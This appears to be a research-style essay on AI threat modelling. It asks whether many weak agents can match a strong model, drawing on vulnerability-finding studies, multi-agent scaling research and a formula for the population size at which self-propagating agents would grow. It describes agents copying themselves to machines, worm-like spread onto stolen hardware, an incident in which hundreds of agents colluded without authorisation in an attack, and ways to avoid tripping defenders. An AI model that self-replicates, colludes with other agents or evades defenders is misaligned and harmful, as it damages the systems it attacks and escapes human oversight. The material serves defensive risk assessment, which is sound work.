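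When correct answers are rare, even a good checker can accept about as many wrong answers as correct ones. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives an example in which 1% of a model's reports are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of correct reports and 1% of wrong ones. Only 48% of the accepted reports are then correct. Running the model ten times as often produces ten times as many accepted reports, but about half are still wrong. If a stronger model's reports were correct 20% of the time, 96% of those accepted by the same checker would be correct. A weaker model therefore needs a better checker to reach the same accuracy among accepted reports.

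### The dispute over finding software flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) introduced an Anthropic model that the company considered too good at hacking to release widely. Two of the flaws the model had found, both in free operating systems, became test cases for whether weaker models could find them too.

The FreeBSD flaw is a textbook mistake. The code copies data from the network into a 128-byte space without checking that it fits. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler and went unnoticed for 27 years. To find it, a reader has to connect a missing check on one number, an arithmetic overflow that lets that number pass two contradictory comparisons, and a later step that crashes the machine.

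Mythos also relied on many attempts. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), Anthropic ran it 1,000 times, for under $20,000, to find the OpenBSD flaw and dozens of other problems. The dispute is therefore about whether many attempts by a weak model can match many by a strong one.

#### Small models and isolated code

AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws, was quick to argue that many attempts by weaker models can replace a stronger one. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company's founder, Fort, gave eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function, separated from the rest of the code. He told them that the function handles network data and that the sender controls the length. All eight found the flaw in a single attempt. On the OpenBSD function, only one of the eight recovered the whole chain of reasoning, although the prompt had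 told the models to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around.

Models that called every function faulty would also score eight out of eight. After a reader pointed this out, Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. They reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right every time on both the original and repaired versions.

#### Whole files

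*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, removed most of the help. Semgrep gave five models the complete file and a general request to find the vulnerability, eight times each. No model fully identified either flaw. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 did best, naming the right function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight runs. On OpenBSD, Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, identifying two of the three components in one run.

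Semgrep's standard was strict. No model earned the top mark even when given only the faulty FreeBSD function, although all three leading commercial models described the basic problem in every run. On a fairer reading, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw about a quarter of the time when given the whole file. At that rate, ten attempts would have a 94% chance of finding it at least once, which supports AISLE's case for repetition.

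As with the ten-trial replication tests, eight failures are also too few to show that a model never succeeds.

In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, an independent test at University College London, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the right file for each of six flaws and allowed three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw every time, and no model found the OpenBSD one. Of the 53 reports the models submitted, six matched the flaw being tested. One other report matched a different known flaw, and some of the rest may describe real problems, but a reviewer would have to read them all to find out.

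Kimi K2's results show how much the hints mattered. The model found the FreeBSD flaw when Fort gave it the function, but missed it in all three attempts with the whole file.

#### Whole codebases

AISLE had published a larger test a few days before Semgrep's. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a scanner that takes a codebase one file at a time. A cheap model first writes a short security briefing on the file, then looks for flaws in a second request. The model then reviews each finding over several rounds, searching the rest of the code for evidence. The prompts include examples of common memory errors, the category that includes the FreeBSD flaw.

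The review stage made a large difference. Three models took part in both of Fort's FreeBSD tests. When given the isolated function, they found the flaw in all nine runs but raised a false alarm in four of nine runs on the repaired code. With the scanner and the whole file, they found the flaw in six of nine runs and raised one false alarm.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw | False alarms |
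|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, isolated code | One function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full | 12 of 18 runs on repaired code |
| Semgrep | Whole file | Partly right in 2 of 40 runs | Partly right in 1 of 40 runs | Not tested on repaired code |
| David and Gervais | Whole file | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs | 47 of 53 reports missed the target |
| Fort, scanner | Whole file, with examples of common errors | 13 of 18 runs | No result given | 1 of 18 runs on repaired code |

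Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort's team examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of stronger coding assistants, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was still investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. The project, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees.

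This is good evidence that cheap models can find new flaws without anyone telling them where to look, but not that they can do the whole job, because people and better models picked out the real bugs from the shortlist. The $100 doesn't include the cost of that work. Fort acknowledges that the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and that some of them went undetected by every model in the test.

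### Whether spending or intelligence decides

Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, compares security to cryptocurrencies in which the computer that does the most work tends to win. Breunig argues that defenders win by spending more than attackers on finding flaws, not by being clever.

The programmer antirez replied that the comparison fails. Someone searching for a cryptocurrency's winning number will find it eventually, but a model has only so many meaningfully different ways to read a piece of code. Once repeated runs have used them up, the model's intelligence becomes the limit. In his view, a weak model could study the OpenBSD code forever without connecting the three parts of the flaw.

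antirez also dismisses apparent successes by weak models. They may report the missing check because it resembles a familiar mistake, without understanding why it matters. Semgrep's results contain a case like this. One DeepSeek run mentioned every component of the OpenBSD flaw, then concluded that the code was safe. But antirez doesn't give counts, and Fort reports that GPT-OSS-120b, the model antirez names as an example, did connect the parts when given the function and a hint. Its chance without the hint could be zero or merely small, and nobody has run enough attempts to tell.

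#### The evidence on budgets

Breunig relies on an exercise called The Last Ones, in which an agent has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Claude Opus 4.6 had the same budget and never finished. It completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos. Both were still improving when the budget ran out, which fits Breunig's argument, but Mythos got further with the same number of tokens.

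Breunig's price of $12,500 per attempt is probably far too high. It matches what 100 million tokens would cost at $125 per million, but many of the tokens in a long run are earlier text that the agent rereads, and these cost less. AISI later put a run of the same length at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Even at five times that price, a run would cost about $425.

The chart also measures longer attempts, not more attempts. An agent that keeps working can correct its mistakes and build on what it has done, while each new attempt starts from nothing. Longer attempts have diminishing returns too. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 2 million to 50 million tokens raises success from 5% to 30%, gaining another 25 points would require raising the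 budget to 1.25 billion.

Stronger models also gain more from a larger token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the most advanced models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one less advanced model. With the larger budget, the less advanced model did better than the most advanced models had with the smaller one, but it trailed them by more hours than when they all had the smaller budget.

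Using a weaker model can save money on tasks it solves reliably. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, on tasks that both models solved every time. On The Last Ones, a V4-Pro run cost $1.19, so 71 runs would cost about as much as one Opus run. But V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that wasn't among the leaders, and 71 runs would get no closer to taking over the network if they all got stuck at the same step.

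#### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks, but its advantage in finding flaws was much less clear. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level, but those organisations had also received a large amount of free computing. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

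In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Extra attempts by a weaker model don't provide these abilities.

Fort's results fit this division. The small models could discuss how to attack FreeBSD, but none proposed Mythos's method, which delivers the attack in 15 separate pieces, and Fort didn't test whether their alternatives worked. The evidence supports Breunig's argument best for searching large amounts of code for familiar mistakes, but it favours antirez's for attacks that need several linked ideas or steps.

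### A test for when attempts can replace capability

A threat modeller can decide whether to count many weak agents as equivalent to a strong one by asking three questions about the task.

A few failed trials can't show that a weak model has no chance of success. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row, yet an attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. After n failures and no successes, the true chance could still be as high as about 3/n, so evaluators should run roughly as many trials as an attacker could afford. If that is too expensive, giving the model hints can help. A model that fails even when shown the faulty function is unlikely to succeed through repeated attempts.

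**Is success easy to check?** An agent that tries to install a copy of itself on another machine finds out at once whether the copy responds, but an expert may have to read every report from an agent that looks for possible flaws. If the weak agents can't check their own work, the modeller should include the cost of a checker, which may have to be a strong model.

Repeated attempts by a weaker model are more likely to succeed when the task can be split. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model has a 30% chance of completing each one. If it must complete all ten in one go, it needs about 170,000 attempts on average. If it can save its progress after each success, it needs only about 33 single-step attempts in total. A search is even easier to split, because a scanner can check each file separately. Splitting doesn't help when the difficulty lies in connecting the parts.

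Applied to the cases above, the questions give different answers:

| Task | Weak model's chance | Cheap to check? | Can be split? | Can attempts replace capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding familiar memory errors | Well above zero | Partly | Yes, by file | Largely, with a good reviewer |
| Finding the OpenBSD flaw | Unknown without hints | Only with a working trigger | Not the hard part | Nobody has shown it |
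| Taking over a 32-step network | Good for early steps only | Yes | Only if progress is saved | Not on current evidence |
| Copying a model to one of many weak machines | 6–19% in tests | Yes | Yes, by machine | Yes, if there are enough machines |

None of these tests penalizes a model for failed attempts. AISI's simulated networks, for example, have no penalty for setting off an alarm. Against real defenders, a failed attempt can end the campaign. If each failure carries a 5% risk of that, an agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt has only a 17% chance of succeeding before defenders stop it, even with no other limit on attempts. An agent with a 30% chance per attempt has a 90% chance. Spreading the attempts across unconnected accounts would help the weak agents, unless the first alarm leads defenders to fix the flaw for everyone.

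## Measuring what agents gain by working together

Agents that communicate can divide up a job and catch each other's mistakes, which agents working separately can't do. They can also waste effort on messages or talk each other into the same wrong answer. Researchers have found both gains and losses from communication, in groups of two to more than a thousand agents. The results differ mostly because the studies used different tasks, organised the agents differently and gave the groups different amounts of computing power.

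### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred independent minds

If 90 of 100 doctors trained in different countries give the same diagnosis, their agreement is strong evidence that the diagnosis is right. Agreement among 90 of 100 copies of one AI model is much weaker evidence, because the copies have the same weights, so a question that misleads one will probably mislead most of the others.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this problem. It converts N correlated answers into the number of independent answers that would carry as much information:

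N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between two agents' answers, and N_eff is the effective number of agents. A group of 100 agents counts as 100 if ρ is 0, but as only about two if ρ is 0.5 and as one if ρ is 1.

This is consistent with the earlier calculations, which treated repeated attempts at a task as independent. Each copy makes its own attempt, but all the copies have the same chance of success, so when that chance is very low, nearly all of them fail.

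Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how the effective number changes as a group grows. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who reported in 1913 that people contribute less each when they work in larger groups. The scaling law assumes that the correlation between agents follows a simple curve, ρ = aN^(−γ), which gives:

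N_eff = N / [1 + a(N − 1)N^(−γ)]

The law has two parameters, which the paper writes as c and β:

- **The overlap, a,** sets how strongly the agents' answers are correlated to begin with.
- **The team-size exponent, γ,** sets how fast that correlation falls as the group grows.

If the exponent is 0, the correlation never falls, and the effective number can't rise above 1/a however many agents join. If the exponent is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but more slowly than the group. At an exponent of 0.25, for example, doubling the effective number of a large group takes about 16 times as many agents. The effective number grows in proportion to the group only if the exponent is 1 or more.

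As a worked example, take 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answering hard maths word problems separately. The fitted values are a = 0.43 and γ = 0.249. Since 30^(−0.249) is about 0.43:

N_eff = 30 / (1 + 0.43 × 29 × 0.43) ≈ 4.7

The 30 copies are equivalent to about five independent agents. When the copies read each other's answers and revise their own, the fitted values change to 0.57 and 0.014, and the effective number drops to 1.8. The table applies the formula to three cases. Its last column is an extrapolation, because the largest group tested had 30 agents.

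| Copies of Qwen2.5-7B | 10 copies | 30 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, answering separately | 3.1 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Maths problems, after debate | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions, answering separately | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

On the multiple-choice questions, a hundred copies are worth barely more than one, even though they never communicate.

A low effective number isn't always a failure, because this version of it measures how varied the answers are, not how good they are. If every copy gives the right answer, the effective number is one. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, got 87% of the multiple-choice questions right on its own, so five debating copies of it had little to correct, and their effective number was 1.02.

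Using different models helps somewhat. Groups drawn equally from three model families had an overlap of 0.35 on the maths problems after debate, which raises the ceiling from about 1.8 agents to 2.9. But models from different families are still far from independent. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports 57,477 head-to-head comparisons, in which pairs from the same family tied 35% of the time and pairs from different families tied 29% of the time.

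The law is practical for threat modellers mainly because they can fit it with a small test. When Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted it to groups of two, three and five, it predicted the results for groups of up to 30 with an average error of 5–12%. But they mostly tested small models on questions with short answers. Thirty agents with an effective number of two can still do more work than two agents. If each of them searches a different file for security flaws, the group covers 30 files, although it will tend to miss the same kinds of flaw in all of them.

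### What debate adds

On the maths problems, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent was right about 10% of the time, and groups that debated were right about 26% of the time. Most of that gain came from taking a second look, since groups did about as well without any useful contact. When Bertalanič and Fortuna showed each agent only its own earlier answer, groups were right 28% of the time. Showing agents answers to unrelated questions instead had much the same effect.

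Debate can also lead agents to agree on wrong answers. In *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), five copies of an 8-billion-parameter model debated a set of exam questions. After debating, all five gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered separately.

Agents can gain more from communicating when they know different things. In another *PACE* experiment, each of five agents saw only part of the evidence needed to choose the right candidate. They chose correctly 18% of the time after a debate and 8% of the time when they voted without talking. A single agent that saw all the evidence chose correctly 93% of the time. The agents rarely shared everything they knew, so even after debating they did worse than random guessing among the four candidates, which would be right 25% of the time.

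### The 45% threshold

Most work that agents do is unlike answering quiz questions. The broadest comparison of single agents and groups on longer tasks is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. An earlier version appeared as *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, which combined nine models, six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work. One way used a single agent, and the other four used groups whose agents worked separately, reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or both reported to a coordinator and debated.

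The main experiments used groups of up to four, and a smaller test went up to nine. Averaged over the models, the best type of group compared with a single agent as follows:

| Task | Single agent | Best type of group |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 32% | 35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% |
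| Office tasks | 63% | 66% |

From these results, Kim and colleagues derived the rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. A strong agent has less to gain from help, while the drawbacks of coordination remain. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set, the rule correctly predicted whether the best group would beat a single agent.

The exact threshold is uncertain. In the statistical model behind it, the benefit of adding agents is 0.040 at an average single-agent score and falls by 0.236 for each standard deviation above that. The benefit therefore reaches zero at 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. But the interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The 16 combinations also came from task sets used to fit the final model.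 Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule, not a universal principle.

The table suggests that whether a task can be divided matters at least as much as the single-agent score. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news. The Minecraft tasks required steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. In a coordinated group, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third did the only necessary work. Excluding financial analysis and Minecraft, the differences in the table are three points or less.

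Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on customer service. They compared a single agent with a team of three in about 7,950 simulated conversations, and capped the team's output based on how much the single agent wrote. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and service that passed their basic checks. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 percentage points. This was partly due to the team's design, because the agent that planned the work never saw the descriptions of the tools. Even so, the results show that a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a group will help.

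### Whether the comparisons were fair

A group of agents usually makes more calls to a model than a single agent, so it may do better because it uses more computing power, not because its members cooperate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies for this problem. In 123 comparisons, a group had beaten one attempt by a single agent. The group's advantage disappeared in 53 of these when the single agent also got several attempts. Six of the nine studies were already sceptical of groups, so the sample probably overstates how often the advantage disappears.

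*PACE* applies the same objection to the work of Kim and colleagues, who limited single agents and groups to the same maximum number of iterations. That limit doesn't guarantee that they used the same amount of computing. In their preprint, Kim and colleagues say that all systems had the same total budget of reasoning tokens, but also that groups used 1.6–6.2 times as many tokens as single agents. Those multiples match the number of turns each system took, so the groups may have taken more turns and written less in each.

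If the groups did get more computing, that could explain why they did better at financial analysis, but not why they did worse at planning.

### Gains up to 1,024 agents

The strongest evidence for large groups comes from Microsoft Research. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours, without internet access or the original code. The agents could run the original program and compare its output with their own. They worked without a coordinator. Each agent claimed a piece of work, tested it and merged it into a shared codebase, while posting short notes about what it had found.

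| Agents | Hidden tests passed, average of five programs | Hidden tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | Not listed |
| 32 | 26.5% | Not listed |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | Not tested | 55.1% |

Only one program, the document converter pandoc, was tested with 1,024 agents. On that program, each doubling from 1 to 128 agents added about 2.4 percentage points on average, and each doubling after that added about 1.4.

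Larger groups were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check. The group of 32 reached that level by 60 minutes and the group of 8 by 90 minutes, while the single agent hadn't reached it after two hours. Speed matters because defenders need time to notice an attack and respond.

Every group had the same six-hour limit, but the groups didn't use the same amount of computing. Allowing for the staggered start, the 1,024 agents ran for about 4,800 agent-hours, roughly 800 times as long as the single agent. Zhan and colleagues also didn't have 1,024 agents each build the program alone and then count only the best result. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from cooperation and how much from extra attempts.

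Other evidence on large groups has similar gaps. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks and also found that larger teams scored higher, with diminishing returns. It adds that OpenAI never tried a single agent on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the result doesn't show that ten thousand agents were necessary. OpenAI's researchers also moved agents between problems and ideas between groups, so the agents didn't organise everything themselves.

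### Why the studies disagree

Some studies find that performance rises and then falls as a group grows. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, gave exam questions to groups of one to eight copies of the same model. In one test on abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. But each subject had only 17 questions, asked three times, so the fall amounts to four answers out of 51. Another model's accuracy on logical reasoning fell by 27 points between one agent and eight, which is harder to attribute to chance. *MECoBench* (2026) found a similar rise and fall for groups of one to five agents in simulated physical environments.

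| Study | Agents | Task | Computing as the group grows | Effect of adding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1–8 | Exam questions | Rises steeply | Helps, then hurts |
| *MECoBench* | 1–5 | Simulated physical tasks | Fixed number of steps | Helps, then hurts |
| Kim and colleagues | 1–9 | Six kinds of agent work | Limited, but perhaps not equal | Depends on the task |
| Zhan and colleagues | 1–1,024 | Rebuilding software | Rises with each agent | Helps, but less and less |

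Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. An exam question has one answer, so extra agents can only repeat it or argue about it. In a large program with thousands of parts, an agent can improve the result by getting one more part working, and it can check that part against the original.

The groups were also organised differently. The agents in the exam study spoke in turn and read everything said before, so total reading grew with the square of the group's size. In *Agensh*, agents worked on their own copies of the code and read mostly short notes. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) arranged more than a thousand agents in networks where each received only some of the others' work. As the networks grew, performance improved along an S-shaped curve before levelling off.

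Whether new agents bring their own computing may be the most important difference for a threat model. When agents share a fixed budget, each new one leaves less for the others. Kim and colleagues estimate in their preprint that ten agents would need about 157 turns for work that takes one agent seven, and conclude that each agent's share of the budget becomes too small beyond three or four agents. In *Agensh*, each new agent brought its own computing. An attacker who spends $10,000 on rented servers has a fixed budget, whereas a worm that spreads to stolen hardware gains both an agent and more computing with each machine it takes over. The results from *Agensh* are therefore more relevant to the worm, provided that its copies can communicate and have a task they can divide.

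The gain from working together also depends on the model. In the exam study, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters never benefited from working in groups, while those with about 70 billion sometimes did. *Agensh* used GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model. But models that are better at a task aren't necessarily better at cooperating. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where they lost nothing by helping, and found that capability didn't predict cooperation. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs.

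None of these experiments compares a large group of weak agents with one strong agent on the same budget, which would be the most direct test of whether numbers can replace intelligence. Until someone runs that test, modellers shouldn't assume that gains measured with strong agents also apply to weak ones.

### The Hugging Face incident

Outside experiments, cooperation has already let agents do more than any of them could have done alone. In a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, about 1,200 agents communicated without authorisation and about 700 of them joined an attack. But the main model was also highly capable, so the incident doesn't separate the effect of numbers from that of intelligence. It doesn't show whether 700 copies of a weaker model would have achieved anything, or whether a few copies of the same model would have achieved almost as much.

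## Calculating the population size above which cooperating agents would multiply

If agents get better at acquiring machines by working together, a large group might gain members faster than it loses them, while a small group of the same agents dies out. Ecologists have studied this possibility in animals since the 1930s. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka derived a formula for the critical population size of AI agents, the number at which gains and losses balance.

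### The Allee effect

In 1932, the ecologists Allee and Bowen published an experiment on goldfish and poison. Allee's book *The Social Life of Animals* (1938) describes how it worked. The researchers put seven groups of ten goldfish into colloidal silver, one litre per group, and put 70 similar fish into a litre each of the same mixture. All the fish died, but those in groups lasted much longer, apparently 507 minutes on average compared with 182. (The book's table seems to have its columns swapped, because it gives the longer time to the isolated fish while the text says the opposite.)

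Slime from the fish changed the silver into a less toxic form, and ten fish made enough to neutralise most of the silver in their litre. When a group of ten got ten times as much silver, the advantage largely or wholly disappeared. The fish had gained from sharing a fixed amount of poison. Agents could gain in the same way if defenders had a fixed amount of attention to divide among them, but not if that attention grew as fast as the group.

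The goldfish experiment measured how long individuals lived, but the same book has a closer example that involves population growth. Single bacteria failed to grow on a plate containing gentian violet, a dye that poisons them, and growth became steady only when 30 or more started together. Thirty bacteria together neutralised at least 200 times as much dye as one, nearly seven times what they could have neutralised separately.

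Ecologists distinguish between weak and strong Allee effects. According to *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed*, a study of polar bears, a weak effect slows growth per individual in small populations but leaves it positive, while a strong effect makes it negative below a certain population size. If a group of five agents had a replacement ratio of 1.05 and a group of 500 had 1.3, the effect would be weak, and even the group of five could establish itself. If the ratios were 0.8 and 1.2, the effect would be strong, and the group of five would probably die out.

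*Population Dynamics with Threshold Effects Give Rise to a Diverse Family* lists several animals that reportedly die out below a threshold density, including the quokka, the woodland caribou and the gypsy moth. But good field evidence is scarce, which *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* attributes mainly to the difficulty of finding animals when there are few of them. Small populations of hidden agents would be hard to study for the same reason.

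A strong Allee effect can also slow an invasion after it has started. *The spread of non‐native species* notes that a few individuals that travel far ahead of the rest may die out even in a good environment. The effect could slow agents less, because an agent that reaches a new cloud provider can keep working with those it left behind.

### The model in three steps

In the version without cooperation, each agent made its own attempt in every round. Crawley and Tanaka now have all N agents work on one shared attempt per round. The model uses three quantities:

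- p(N) is the chance that the shared attempt succeeds when N agents take part.
- κ is now the average number of agents that a joint success adds per existing agent. If κ is 0.5, a success by 16 agents adds eight.
- μ is still the fraction of agents lost in each round.

On average, the population gains κp(N) agents per member in each round and loses μ. Its growth per agent is therefore:

κp(N) − μ

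The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if p(N) is smaller. If κ is no larger than μ, the population can't grow even if success is certain.

The next step is to say how p(N) depends on the size of the group. Crawley and Tanaka treat the job as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, where each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore. If each step has ten branches, searching one step deeper takes about ten times as much work, and so ten times as many agents. They assume that each extra step turns the same fraction of the remaining failures into successes. This gives:

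p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here N_ref is the size of a group that evaluators have tested, and p_ref is its success rate. The exponent β, the collaboration gain, sets how fast the chance of failure falls as agents join. In the tree, β is larger when each step resolves more failures and smaller when each step has more branches. If β is 0.035, doubling the group removes 2.4% of the remaining failures, and a tenfold increase removes 7.7%.

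At the critical size, p(N) equals μ/κ. Solving for N gives:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory has tested 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time. The break-even success rate, μ/κ, is 20%, and β is 0.035. The bracketed term is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical size of about 463 agents.

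The table shows how the population changes above and below that size. It uses assumed values of 10% for μ and 0.5 for κ because the example fixes only the ratio μ/κ.

| Agents | Chance of joint success | Average gain per round | Average loss per round | Net growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | −5% |
| 100 | 15.6% | 7.8 | 10 | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20% | 46 | 46 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 111 | 100 | +1.1% |
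| 10,000 | 28.2% | 1,408 | 1,000 | +4.1% |

A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population shrink and might conclude that the model was safe. If the agents did not cooperate, that conclusion would hold for a population of any size.

Crawley and Tanaka call growth above the critical size "takeoff", but in their example it starts slowly. A population of 1,000 would need about 47 rounds to double. If a round lasted a day, defenders would have almost seven weeks before the population doubled. If it lasted an hour, they would have about two days.

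### How capability trades off against numbers

Small changes to the inputs move the critical size a long way:

| Change to the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| No change | 463 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time | 90 |
| 16 agents succeed 5% of the time | 2,170 |
| β is 0.069 | 88 |
| β is 0.025 | 1,780 |
| Break-even success rate is 25% | 2,930 |
| Break-even success rate is 30% | 21,000 |

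In this model, adding agents can compensate for lower capability, but it takes many more of them. If the tested group's success rate halves from 10% to 5%, the population has to be nearly five times as large to grow. Conversely, raising the success rate by five percentage points cuts the number needed by four-fifths. At a success rate of 20%, the 16 agents would break even. A model upgrade could therefore move a population from safely below the threshold to above it, even if no one adds an agent.

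The same steepness helps defenders. If κ is 0.5, raising losses from 10% to 15% a round increases the break-even success rate to 30%, which makes the critical size about 45 times as large.

The formula is sensitive to small errors because it raises the bracket to the power 1/β, which is nearly 29 in the example. An error of 1% in the bracket changes the answer by about a third, so ordinary sampling error is enough to make a forecast unreliable. If evaluators run the group of 16 a hundred times and it succeeds ten times, the standard error is three percentage points. The critical size would be 176 if the true rate were 13%, and 1,180 if it were 7%.

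### Other ways that cooperation could scale

In their main model, Crawley and Tanaka assume that a group's useful work grows in proportion to its number of members. They also try three less favourable assumptions, keeping the other inputs from the example.

If agents duplicate some of each other's work, the group's total work grows more slowly than its size. If total work grows as N^0.72, so that doubling the group raises it by about 65%, the critical size rises to about 1,714. Applying this correction to a β estimated from the success rates of real groups would count any duplication twice.

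A bottleneck matters more. If every discovery has to pass through one coordinator with limited time, useful work levels off as the population grows. Crawley and Tanaka set the scale at which this happens to 1,500 agents. With β at 0.035, the critical size rises only to about 550. But if β is below about 0.026, the success rate levels off before it reaches 20%, and no population can grow.

In the last variant, congestion reduces useful work once there are more than 1,500 agents. Growth is then possible only between about 761 and 2,610 agents. A population in that range would grow towards 2,610 and stop. Crawley and Tanaka point out that work falls only if the congestion is unavoidable. If surplus agents could sit idle or split into separate groups, work would level off instead.

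Cooperation could also scale better than the main model assumes. Extending the example's curve down to a single agent gives a success rate of about 0.8%. If agents at that level made independent attempts and shared the first success with everyone, a group of 27 would succeed 20% of the time. The main model needs 463 agents to reach the same rate because it assumes that most failures come from hard cases, which often remain unsolved even after a lot of extra searching. If most failures come from bad luck instead, the critical size could be far smaller.

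### How little the data say about β

Nobody has measured how group size affects the success of attempts to add agents. The closest figures come from OpenAI, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol alone and in groups of 4 and 16, at five levels of reasoning effort. In one of the tests, SEC-Bench Pro, agents have to produce a working attack on a known software flaw. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β separately at each level of effort. The last two columns below show the results of using their β values in the example.

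| Reasoning effort | Fitted β | Critical size, main model | Critical size if gains level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.025 | 1,780 | None |
| Medium | 0.044 | 233 | 251 |
| High | 0.043 | 248 | 269 |
| Extra high | 0.027 | 1,255 | About 2,700 |
| Maximum | 0.069 | 88 | 90 |

The same model on the same test gives critical sizes that differ by a factor of 20, in no clear order. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the fitted β ranges from 0.113 to 0.328, which would put the critical size between 23 and 45. A modeller has no good reason to prefer either test, since neither measures whether agents can add other agents.

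The fits are also weak. Each curve starts at the single agent's score, so only two points are left to test its shape, and OpenAI's report gives neither the number of trials nor the standard errors. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that many other curves would fit the same points and make very different predictions for larger groups. They treat the fits only as a check that the data don't contradict their model.

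Three of the values in the table don't fit the example if the same curve holds down to one agent. If a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, a β above 0.038 would give a single agent a negative success rate. The critical sizes of 88, 233 and 248 are therefore possible only if cooperation helps more above 16 agents than below. With β capped at 0.038, the critical size would be at least 355.

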